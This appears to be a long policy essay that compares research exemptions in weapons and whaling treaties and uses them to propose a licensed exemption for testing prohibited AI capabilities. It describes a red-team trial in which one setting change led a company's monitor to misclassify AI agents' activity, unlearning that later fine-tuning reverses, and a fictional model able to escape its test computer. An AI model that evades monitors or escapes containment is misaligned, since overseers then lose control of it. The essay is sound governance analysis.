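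The treaty doesn't specify how many mines a country may keep, so each government decides how many are necessary. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 62 countries that keep mines under the exception, out of the 166 that had joined by then. Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000, another 21 countries held more than 1,000, and the remaining 39 held 1,000 or fewer. Some countries train more deminers than others, but it is hard to see why one would need 12 times as many mines as another for the same kind of work.

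Governments report each year how many mines they have kept. No inspectors routinely count them, although members can ask one another for explanations and vote to send a fact-finding mission. Training normally uses mines up, so an unchanged total suggests that nobody is training with them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has long complained that some countries appear to keep mines without using them. Angola disposed of its last 511 retained mines in 2024. It was the only country to report giving up its retained mines between the treaty's 2024 review conference and its 2025 meeting, according to UNODA (2025), the United Nations disarmament office.

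The worst outcome of the training exception would be a country using its training mines in a war. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and that Finland and Poland were due to leave early in 2026. Humanity & Inclusion's *How to defend the landmine treaty* reports that all five have now withdrawn. They cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and nothing now obliges Finland to use its mines only for training. But 12,000 mines spread along Finland's 1,300-kilometre border with Russia would be about nine per kilometre, too few to matter much. The right to withdraw has probably damaged the ban more than the training exception has.

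### Small quantities of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals except for listed purposes, which include medicine, research and "protection against chemical weapons", according to the text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty sets numerical limits on this exception. An army can therefore make a small amount of nerve agent to test its gas masks.

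Stricter rules apply to the chemicals on a list called Schedule 1, such as sarin and VX. Under OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a country may use these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total. Most production has to take place at one small facility, with three exceptions:

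- One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Approved sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
- Laboratories making less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals don't have to declare it.

A laboratory doing protective work can't use the 100-gram exception, so the treaty restricts defence work more than medical work. This makes sense, because defence researchers are the most likely to want an agent in a form that resembles a weapon. The exception still leaves some risk, since 100 grams of VX contains thousands of lethal doses.

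A country that plans to run the small facility has to give the OPCW information about it in advance (OPCW 2020). Inspectors then visit and compare the amounts they find with the amounts declared. Under the treaty, a factory that makes a banned agent as an unavoidable by-product doesn't count as a weapons plant if the agent is no more than 3 per cent of its output and the factory is open to declaration and inspection. The owner has a reason to report the by-product because the factory's legality depends partly on reporting it.

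The best-known breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not involve declared laboratories exceeding their allowance. Syria, for instance, hid parts of its programme from inspectors and used sarin after joining. This is modest evidence that the exception works, although a small abuse inside a declared laboratory might never become public.

The list of chemicals has been slow to change. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that members first amended the list in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier and attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal, but research laboratories didn't have to count them towards the Schedule 1 limits until the amendment.

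### Making a germ in order to defend against it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", according to the definition quoted in NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025). Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease, for instance with vaccines. The convention sets no numerical limit on quantities. A cap in grams would achieve little, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial.

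The treaty has no inspection body either. According to NTI, members hold a review conference every five years, exchange information to build confidence, and can complain to the UN Security Council. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. Dando and Whitby (2025) recount that the talks collapsed in 2001 when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would not "improve our ability to verify" compliance and would do little to deter cheats.

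Mahley had a point, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and someone can carry a germ out of a building in their pocket. But without inspectors, it is almost impossible to test a government's claim about its purpose. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992.

The hardest disputes concern threat assessment, in which scientists make or modify a dangerous germ to learn what an enemy could do with it. In 2001, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, with no live germs in it. The Pentagon was also planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The US government maintained that all of this work was defensive.

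The anthrax plan is easier to defend than the bomb, because a small amount of anthrax for testing a vaccine has an obvious protective justification. The treaty's separate ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no exception for protection and covers anything "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". American lawyers could argue that a replica built for study has no hostile purpose. Critics could answer that the original was designed for hostile use, and that any country could give the same excuse for a real weapon.

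Supporters of threat assessment argue that nobody can know whether a vaccine stops a modified germ without testing it on one. Opponents object that researchers might create a danger that didn't exist before, which could then escape or give someone else the idea. They also worry about how other countries will see the research. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) describes the area between offence and defence as gray and wide. It accepts that the stated intent of American policy is peaceful, but warns that some of this research might breach the treaty and encourage other countries to start their own "defensive" programmes. In *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, Meier, Borrie and colleagues (2006) reprinted an essay by Jonathan Tucker, who asked in its title whether the cure was worse than the disease.

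The opponents' case is strongest when the enemy's germ is hypothetical. The Pentagon at least had evidence that Russian scientists had made the anthrax strain. A laboratory that invents new threats and then defends against them can go on indefinitely, because there is always another modification to try. AI researchers who give a model a dangerous flaw to practise removing it face the same objection.

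### The last smallpox virus

In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member countries vote, declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over, leaving two official stocks, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at a Russian state laboratory.

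WHO planned to destroy both stocks of smallpox virus in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but the United States and other developed countries wanted more time for research. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a new date, which it then repeatedly postponed, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" because the research wouldn't be finished that year, but set no new deadline. VOA reported that fear of bioterrorism prompted the decision, and that American officials wanted a new date only once the research had produced results.

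According to Tanne, in *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*, the Assembly again decided to keep the virus in 2005 and also considered letting scientists genetically manipulate fragments of it. In 2007 it asked for a major review of the research to discuss in 2011, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Delegates argued for two days at the 2011 meeting. The United States proposed a five-year delay, Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed, and the Assembly settled on three years, KFF reports. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, with another review due by 2029, 36 years after the original date for destroying it.

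One reason for the delays was that scientists wanted better vaccines, drugs and tests in case smallpox returned. The work produced some of them, including tecovirimat, which US regulators approved in 2018 as the first drug for the disease. Governments also feared that somebody had kept a secret stock of the virus. That fear looked more reasonable in 2014, when staff found forgotten vials of it in a storeroom near Washington.

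But the reasons for keeping the smallpox virus have changed over time. WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research now lists preventing mpox, a related disease, among them. This may be a good use of the virus, but if new uses can justify keeping it, the research may never end. The two countries that hold the stocks have also been the main advocates of keeping them. Since 2002 they have benefited from the lack of a deadline, because the stocks remain unless the Assembly agrees to destroy them.

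WHO's control over the research itself is much tighter. Its committee oversees every project that uses live virus and every inspection of the two sites. No other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material. WHO inspects each site every two years. Its inspectors visited the CDC in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to deal with smaller weaknesses.

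### Whales killed for research

Governments have argued more about the research exception in the 1946 whaling convention than about any of the others. Article VIII allows a government to give its citizens permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. Permit holders are supposed to process the whales they kill, and they can sell the meat.

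This mattered little until the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body that runs the convention, agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Japan objected and kept hunting, then withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA. Iceland also took up research whaling. It killed about 90 whales a year between 1986 and 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by campaign groups.

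Research whaling was much smaller than the commercial hunt it replaced. IWC's *Total catches* shows that Japan took 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in the 1986–87 season and 273 in the next, a fall of 86 per cent. But later catches stayed close to the maximum allowed. From 1995, Japan planned to kill 400 minke whales a year, plus or minus 10 per cent, which set an upper limit of 440. In nine of the next ten seasons, the recorded catch was between 438 and 452. This pattern could reflect a research team's wish for as many samples as possible or a company's wish for more meat to sell.

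In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with a larger programme, JARPA II. It aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, and had no end date. In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between countries.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that a government has discretion over whether to grant a permit to kill whales for research and on what conditions, but that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Japan therefore had to explain the objective basis for its decision to issue permits. The court rejected Japan's initial argument that it should intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, clearly unreasonable or made in bad faith.

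The court asked two questions:

1. Did the programme involve scientific research?
2. Were its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated aims?

The court accepted, without defining scientific research, that JARPA II could broadly count as such. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and killing whales only where no other method would work, but the court thought these described good science rather than what the treaty meant.

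The court decided the case on the second question. It did not ask whether Japan's aims were worthwhile or whether there was a better way to achieve them. It accepted that some of the data could come only from dead whales, and that selling the meat did not by itself make the whaling commercial. Officials could have mixed motives, as long as the research alone justified the number of whales killed.

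Japan could not show that the number of whales it planned to kill was reasonable for its research aims. Its planned minke catch was roughly double that of its previous programme, JARPA, although the two programmes had largely the same aims. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could reduce the catch. By Japan's own calculations, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year were too few to produce the information it wanted. Experts called by both sides agreed that Japan had not been transparent about how it chose the minke figure.

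The fleet's catches weakened Japan's case further. It killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. Over seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan left its targets unchanged and told the court that it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catch. If so, it was hard to see why it needed permission to kill 850 minke whales. After killing about 3,600 of them, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither addressed the programme's aims.

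In March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under JARPA II. One of the dissenting judges, Hisashi Owada of Japan, thought the majority had misunderstood the basic character of the convention and used the wrong method to interpret it.

Although Japan's programme broke the rules, the court found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had followed the convention's procedure, which required it to send its plans to the IWC's Scientific Committee for comment before issuing permits. The committee could not make a binding assessment, and when its members disagreed it usually avoided adopting the majority's view.

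### What Japan did next

On the day of the judgment, Japan's government said that it was disappointed but would abide by the ruling (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014). It cancelled the next season's Antarctic catch, then in 2015 began a new research programme with a twelve-year limit and a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also changed the terms on which it accepted the court's jurisdiction so that other countries could no longer sue it there over research on marine life.

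The new programme didn't breach the court's order, which covered only JARPA II. The judges had refused Australia's request for a broader order because they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning when considering future permits. Japan did so to some extent, setting a target less than half the old one and giving the programme an end date. But the new target of 333 whales was still more than three times the fleet's 2012–13 catch. A test based on a programme's stated aims gives a government a reason to write a better plan, but the programme's real purpose may stay the same.

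In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the IWC had ignored its duty to support an orderly whaling industry and had never properly carried out the review of the commercial whaling ban that was due by 1990. Japan would resume commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stop whaling in the Antarctic, where it had been killing hundreds of whales a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Payne and Ley's *Japan withdraws from the International Whaling Convention* records that Australian ministers welcomed the end of the Antarctic hunt. Japan still hunts whales, and Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido* reports a national quota of 145 for the 2026 minke season and a catch of 88 the year before.

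The exception was probably a loophole that let Japan ignore the ban for three decades, but it probably also kept Japan in the convention during that time, catching far fewer whales than before. Japan never accepted that commercial whaling should stop permanently, and a better-drafted exception would not have changed its position.

### How the limits compare

| | Permitted purpose | Limit on quantity | Outside checks | End date |
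|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Training and developing clearance methods | The minimum "absolutely necessary" | Yearly reports, no routine inspection | None |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | One tonne per country, with lower caps for most sites | Declaration and inspection, except for the smallest laboratories | None |
| Germs and toxins | Preventing disease, protection, other peaceful uses | Whatever the purpose justifies | None required | None |
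| Smallpox virus | Research overseen by WHO | Two sites | Inspection every two years | Several dates set and postponed |
| Whales | Scientific research | Whatever the government issuing the permit decides | A committee that can comment but not refuse | None, though a permit may have one |

All five exceptions state a purpose, but this alone has restrained people very little. Words like "protective" and "research" describe intent, and a government can usually find a protective or scientific reason for something it already wants to do. The International Court of Justice made the word "research" more effective as a limit by comparing the stated aim with things outsiders could check, such as the size of the catch and the number of papers.

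Numerical limits are easier to enforce than qualitative ones. An inspector who finds 15 kilograms of nerve agent at a site with a limit of 10 doesn't have to consider anyone's motives. Nobody can say with the same confidence that 12,000 landmines are too many, because the landmine treaty sets no number. But people may treat a numerical limit as an entitlement, as Japan's whalers seem to have done.

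Whale meat also had buyers, which gave people a financial reason to stretch the research exception. The court found evidence that funding had influenced JARPA II's design. There is no similar lawful market for a used landmine or a vial of smallpox. An exemption for building powerful AI models would be closer to the whaling exception, because a model built for a safety test could be worth a lot of money.

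The five records don't show conclusively which limit works best. Far more governments openly want to hunt whales than to have nerve gas, so the chemical exception might have caused little trouble even under weaker rules. Abuse is also most likely to go unnoticed where there are no inspectors, so the biological record may look better than it is. Still, the exceptions with regular inspections, for nerve agents and smallpox, have led to fewer public disputes about the work done under them than the biological and whaling exceptions have.

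None of these exceptions has ended because its work was complete. Governments agreed end dates in advance only for the smallpox exception, and they postponed them whenever the countries holding the virus said they needed longer. An end date is useful only if reaching it has consequences. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets no end date for its testing exceptions.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

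Model weights are much harder to count than mines, chemicals or whales. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing, and a laboratory that gives away a copy still has the original, whereas a country that gives away 100 of its 500 mines has 400 left.

An inspector who watches soldiers blow up a mine knows that it is gone, but one who watches engineers delete a file of model weights knows only that one copy is gone. Inspectors can use a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that a file is the one a laboratory declared. They can't use it to rule out other copies, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

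Even an accurate count of copies would be a poor measure of the danger. Killing 850 whales does more harm than killing 100, but one copy of a model can run as thousands of agents if its owner has enough chips. Inspectors would learn more from a quota on computing power, testing sites or people with access than from a quota on copies.

Smallpox is the closest match to a dangerous AI model, because a virus also multiplies and WHO limits where people keep it rather than how much they have. Like a model, it exists partly as information. Scientists have published its genetic sequence, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post. Destroying the last vials would therefore no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. But rebuilding a virus takes a laboratory and rare skills, while anyone with a suitable computer can run a stolen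 model.

The court's test also works only when there is time to apply it. The judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, but stopping the programme was still worthwhile because the harm grew with each whale killed. The same kind of review would suit a programme that generates illegal images, where each unnecessary test adds a little harm, but it would be useless against a model that could do irreversible damage the first time it escaped.

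In one respect, an AI exemption under national law would be easier to police than the treaty exemptions. Most of the treaties' problems arose because the governments using the exemptions had also agreed the rules, could refuse inspection and were free to leave. A company testing a model can't do any of this. Police can search its offices, a regulator can withdraw its permission to test, and if it moves abroad it may lose the right to sell in the country it left. These advantages disappear if the government itself does the testing, or if the ban is a treaty between countries that don't trust one another.

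## Which conditions would keep an exemption from being abused?

A company can abuse a testing exemption without lying about its tests. It can run the tests it promised, delete the results and still end up with a stronger product, because engineers who learn to provoke a dangerous ability also learn how to produce it. An exemption needs conditions that address this as well as fraud, but that are light enough for small organisations to test.

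### How companies and regulators can go wrong

The simplest abuse is to label product development as research. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, point out that the EU AI Act's exclusion for systems with the "sole purpose" of research depends on people's intentions, which change over time and are hard to prove afterwards. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research but doesn't define scientific research. Courts can sometimes recognise a pretext. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), several companies accused of infringing American patents claimed an exemption for experiments while doing work meant to raise revenue, and they lost.

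A project's purpose can also widen without anyone planning it, as happened with the smallpox stocks. In AI companies, the same team may do research and build products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes datasets meant only for research that ended up in commercial systems, sometimes by accident and sometimes through deliberate "data laundering". Managers who benefit from such reuse have little reason to look for it.

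A tester might also keep what it made. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) discusses a similar problem with companies that train models on data they had no right to use. If a company that gets caught only has to delete the data, it still has the model, and it profits from breaking the rule whenever the penalty costs less than a licence. A tester that deletes its illegal images but keeps the fine-tuned model that produced them benefits in the same way.

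An honest tester can suffer thefts and leaks, or have trouble with contractors, as Anthropic did when its hacking tests reached real organisations. But a company might choose a lightly supervised contractor on purpose. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a Belgian company that collects data at home and then hires an Indian company to test its model on patients in India. They also imagine a developer that splits a medical system into three parts and submits only one for approval. A developer could separate an image generator from an add-on file just as easily, so an authorisation should cover everything the tester plans to combine.

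The regulator may come to depend on the companies it authorises. If a few testers pay fees that cover its costs, as Britain's rules could require, losing one of them could leave it short of money. It also needs expert staff, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it.

Rules can also fail by being too narrow or too complicated. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that researchers face a "maze of exceptions" and may stop publishing models alongside their papers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites studies showing that evaluators are already concentrated in well-resourced places and that the Global South has too few of them. If only large developers could meet an exemption's conditions, the public would have to rely on those developers' claims about their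 own products.

### What each condition catches

No single condition deals with all of these problems, and each has a cost.

| Condition | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named testers | Offenders who claim to be researchers once caught | A dishonest employee of an approved tester | Newcomers struggle to get in |
| Stated removal goal | Work with no plausible link to safety | A false but well-written plan | Less open-ended research |
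| Approval before work starts | Oversized or needless experiments | Later changes to the work | Delay |
| Caps on scale and copies | Tests that grow into products | Harm from one small model | Weaker results from some experiments |
| Isolation | Leaks and attacks through a network | Insiders and undiscovered flaws | Separate hardware and slower work |
| Independent observers | Undeclared work and weak safeguards | Work at a secret site | Staff time and exposure of trade secrets |
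| Tamper-evident logs | Later changes to the record | Events that nobody recorded | Storage and staff to read the logs |
| End date | Projects that drift on | Abuse before the date | Some useful work stops early |
| Proof of deletion | Careless storage | Hidden copies | Later researchers can't recheck the results |
| Incident reports | Faults that several testers share | Incidents that nobody notices | Bad publicity and lawsuits |
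| Penalties | Deliberate breaches by companies with a lot to lose | Breaches that nobody detects | Severe penalties scare off honest testers |

A cap on scale should depend on the experiment. The regulator could ask how small a training run could be and still answer the tester's question, then set the cap slightly above that. Limiting the number of copies is harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that developers normally spread many copies of a model over different chips and save more as training goes on. It makes more sense to limit which buildings and machines may hold the weights.

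In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in the next entry. A tester could still rewrite the whole log, so it should send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. This protects the record from later changes, but the tester could still enter false information at the start. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes this weakness in a method that relies on training logs. The model's owner controls the logs and can alter particular steps without retraining the model.

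Chips could eventually keep records that their owners can't forge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip could occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights in its memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that secure hardware needs more research before regulators can use it to check what AI chips are doing. Until then, a person has to monitor how the chips are used.

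### Who should watch, and who should get in?

An observer inside a company can find problems that the company's own reports leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators about the same access as employees who assess similar risks. In a trial in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the software misclassify the agents' activity, so Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. Someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this.

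The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was more limited. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site and couldn't query the model involved. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would control the rest of the text and disclose whether the cuts affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator published anything. Such a clause might persuade a company to volunteer, but it would be a mistake in an exemption from a ban, because a company could withdraw as soon as the observer found a problem. The observer should also report serious breaches straight to the regulator,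 whereas Charnock and colleagues would mostly take concerns to the company's leaders and board first.

The observer has to be independent, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), existing standards give little guidance on how to achieve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling those companies other services. Experts are so scarce that barring everyone who owns AI shares might leave too few observers, so it would be more practical to bar them only from observing companies in which they have a stake. The regulator should also choose the observer and collect the fee, so that the company can't replace an observer it dislikes.

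Few universities or charities could afford all this. A government could instead run a shared testing centre with its own isolated machines, logs and observers, where outside researchers could apply to run experiments. The regulator could require authorised developers to supply their models to the centre, so that they couldn't keep critics out. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes. A public centre could also favour applicants who know its staff if nobody checked its decisions, so the regulator should give written reasons when it refuses an application and allow an appeal.

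### How can a regulator tell a safety test from development?

After engineers remove a model's hacking ability, they might run a relearning test, which trains the model on hacking examples. Someone who wanted a hacking model might run the same code on the same data. The regulator could tell the two apart by their intent, their method, or what they keep afterwards.

Under a test of intent, an exemption depends on why someone acted. This matches most people's sense of fairness, but companies often have several motives and can easily claim the one that qualifies. The test can also deny an exemption to honest people. Meszaros and colleagues describe a system that developers built to screen patients but then decided to use only for research. Read literally, the EU's exclusion for scientific research doesn't cover the system, because research wasn't its original purpose. Meszaros and colleagues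 think this result would be illogical.

A regulator can test a study's method by checking whether the experiment suits its stated aim, much as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's whaling. A genuine study of how to remove a dangerous ability should measure that ability before and after the attempted removal, use harmless substitutes where they would work, and stop once it has an answer. The regulator can check most of this before the work starts. But a dishonest company can pass the test by hiring someone to design a good experiment, and honest researchers exploring a new problem may fail it because they don't yet know what to measure.

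A retention test checks what the tester still has when the work is over. The exemption has worked as intended if the tester keeps only scores, a repaired model and a description of the repair. A tester that also keeps the hacking model, or uses the training method in a product, has gained the ability that the law prohibits. This test doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, and it removes much of what a tester could gain by cheating. Its main weakness is that it comes too late if the model escapes during the work. It also can't remove the knowledge that engineers gained.

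The US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, quoted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, combines all three tests. The researcher must act "solely" for testing or repair, must act in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

The regulator should judge the method before it approves an experiment and, once the experiment ends, check what the tester has kept. Intent should matter mainly for punishment, because a company that planned to deceive the regulator deserves a harsher penalty than one that made a mistake.

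### Can a tester prove that it has deleted a model?

American regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models, a remedy lawyers call "algorithmic disgorgement" or "model destruction" (*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes two cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' biometric data. A 2024 order gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid 45 days to delete images collected for face recognition and any models derived from them. Both companies had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, because outsiders can't easily check it. Further training can also make a surviving copy hard to recognise.

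Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Even a perfect training log wouldn't prove that the developer had kept no copy, because the developer might have extracted the weights from the chips by measuring physical signals such as power use.

Cryptographers can prove narrower claims. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector typically sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then sends queries that it can answer only if it has stored that data. Many versions fail if another computer can help with the answers. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) designed three that still work if communication with the other computer is slow. Such a proof shows that one device has erased its memory, but another device may hold a copy of what was erased. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove,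 without revealing the weights, that an owner ran an agreed unlearning procedure. It doesn't prove that the owner deleted the original model, which might survive in an archive.

Regulators therefore need to plan for deletion before a test begins. They need to know which machines may hold the model, keep those machines off other networks, and have an observer watch the tester destroy the drives. A named manager should then swear that no other copy exists. These steps wouldn't stop a determined company or government, but they would catch most careless testers and make cheating risky for employees, who would have to lie under oath or keep quiet about a colleague who had.

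### A model clause

The clause below is a sketch that could be added to a national ban.

To prevent abuse, the exemption should cover only work that the regulator has authorised under the following rules. The regulator may authorise named testers, at named sites, to find, measure or remove a prohibited capability, or to check that it has gone, but may not authorise training above any limit on scale in the ban. The application must explain the goal, why lawful substitutes are not enough, and the smallest experiment that would work. The tester must isolate the work, check the isolation before each test, admit an observer chosen by the regulator, and send the regulator a fingerprint of its logs every day. It may use the results to reduce or block the capability, but needs separate approval for any other use. The authorisation ends after 12 months. The tester must then destroy everything it could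 not lawfully hold without the authorisation, and a named manager must swear that it has done so. The tester must report any escape, theft or unexpected prohibited capability within 24 hours, and prosecutors may not charge a person over an accident that the person promptly reports. A tester that deliberately or recklessly breaks these rules loses the exemption's protection, while other breaches lead only to a fine. The tester must compensate outsiders for any harm, whether or not it was careless.

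Only licence holders can use the scope exclusion in paragraph 1. Paragraph 8 prevents an engineer from being treated as a sex offender because of a late deletion. Under paragraph 6, the work stops unless the regulator approves a new application, which is the opposite of the rule for the smallpox stocks.

### Three testers under the clause

**An honest developer.** Calder Images, the fictional London company, gets an authorisation to find out whether its image generator can produce CSAM. It can, so Calder's engineers retrain the model using some of the prohibited output and test it again. It is unclear whether the British definition of testing covers that retraining, but paragraph 2 clearly allows it. When the authorisation ends, a technician overlooks a folder of 40 images. The observer notices, and Calder pays a fine. Calder wants to keep some images for testing next year's model, but it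 has to apply again, and the regulator could reasonably ask a charity to hold them instead. The main burdens on Calder are a later release and an observer in the building.

**A company using safety as cover.** Halden Systems, also fictional, sells software that looks for weaknesses in customers' networks. The law bans AI that can break into networks without human direction. Halden applies to build such a model so it can study how to remove the ability. Its plan is poorly suited to that stated aim, with ten months of training and two weeks of removal tests, so the regulator approves a much smaller experiment. Halden runs it properly and destroys the model. One of its engineers then joins the product team and uses a training method she developed during the tests.

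This breaches paragraph 5, but the breach would be hard to prove because the product team could say it had invented the method itself. The regulator could make people who work on such tests wait six months before joining a related product team, though this would slow down honest companies too, and small ones might not have enough staff to comply. The clause would therefore stop Halden from keeping a banned model but might not stop it from profiting from what its engineers learned.

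**A tester may be unable to remove what it finds.** The Merrow Institute, a fictional university laboratory, is testing the programming skill of a developer's unreleased model. It finds that the model can escape from its test computer, an ability the law prohibits. Merrow tells the regulator the same day and gets permission to attempt a repair. Unlearning appears to work, but the ability returns after 20 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary programming manuals. Merrow has followed the clause and faces no penalty. It must delete its copy when the authorisation ends, but the developer still has the original, and the regulator must decide what happens to it.

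### When should the developer have to destroy the model?

The developer should have to destroy the original if repair has failed and a single theft or escape could do irreversible damage. Merrow's discovery meets that standard if the model could also copy itself or attack important systems once it was out. Locking the model away would be cheaper for the developer, but it would leave a permanent target for thieves. Barnett estimates that an advanced model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a thief would need far fewer resources than the developer.

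The rule can be milder for a capability that does harm one use at a time. Calder should destroy the copy it fine-tuned to make CSAM, because nobody has a lawful use for it once the tests are over. It could keep its general image generator on its own servers if the safeguards there worked well. It shouldn't publish the generator's weights unless the repair also survived relearning tests.

Regulators need a standard for deciding whether a repair has worked. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* mentions unlearning as a possible finer-grained and certainly cheaper alternative to destroying a whole model, but in the experiments described earlier, unlearning was often reversed. A reasonable test is to compare the repaired model with a similar one that never learned the skill. If both need about the same amount of training to acquire it, the repair has probably removed the ability. If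 the repaired model needs much less, some of the ability remained. For a large model, the comparison may have to be an estimate, since training a second one could cost millions. If both models learn the skill quickly, the danger comes from their general ability, and the developer can't solve it by unlearning.

A company that deliberately trains a prohibited model without permission should lose the model even if engineers could repair it. Otherwise the company would keep most of what it gained by breaking the law, and other companies would have a reason to do the same.

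The model shouldn't be destroyed immediately unless even storing it is too dangerous. Merrow's regulator might need a month to study it in a sealed facility and learn how the ability arose. The regulator should also keep inspecting the developer after the deadline for destroying it, because nobody can be certain that every copy is gone.

### Who would object?

Developers have become more willing to accept observers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have committed their companies to hosting them, and Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. But companies worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to hand over a report by its own security consultant. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose participating companies to such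 risks while protecting those that refuse. Under the clause, every authorised tester has to accept an observer, though a company could still avoid one by not testing.

Independent researchers have more reason to dislike the clause. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who followed published rules, without requiring a company's approval, and they observed that fear of reprisals pushes researchers towards less important problems. Requiring a regulator's approval could have the same effect. They are right about tests that involve no illegal material and no dangerous model, and no one should need a licence for those. The case for advance approval is stronger when a test involves CSAM or a model that can attack real networks, because a well-meaning but incompetent tester can do serious harm.

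Child-protection groups mostly support authorised testing but also want a duty to test. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* calls for compulsory assessment before release, which would be compatible with the clause. The foundation is likely to become an authorised tester, which gives it useful experience but also an interest in the outcome.

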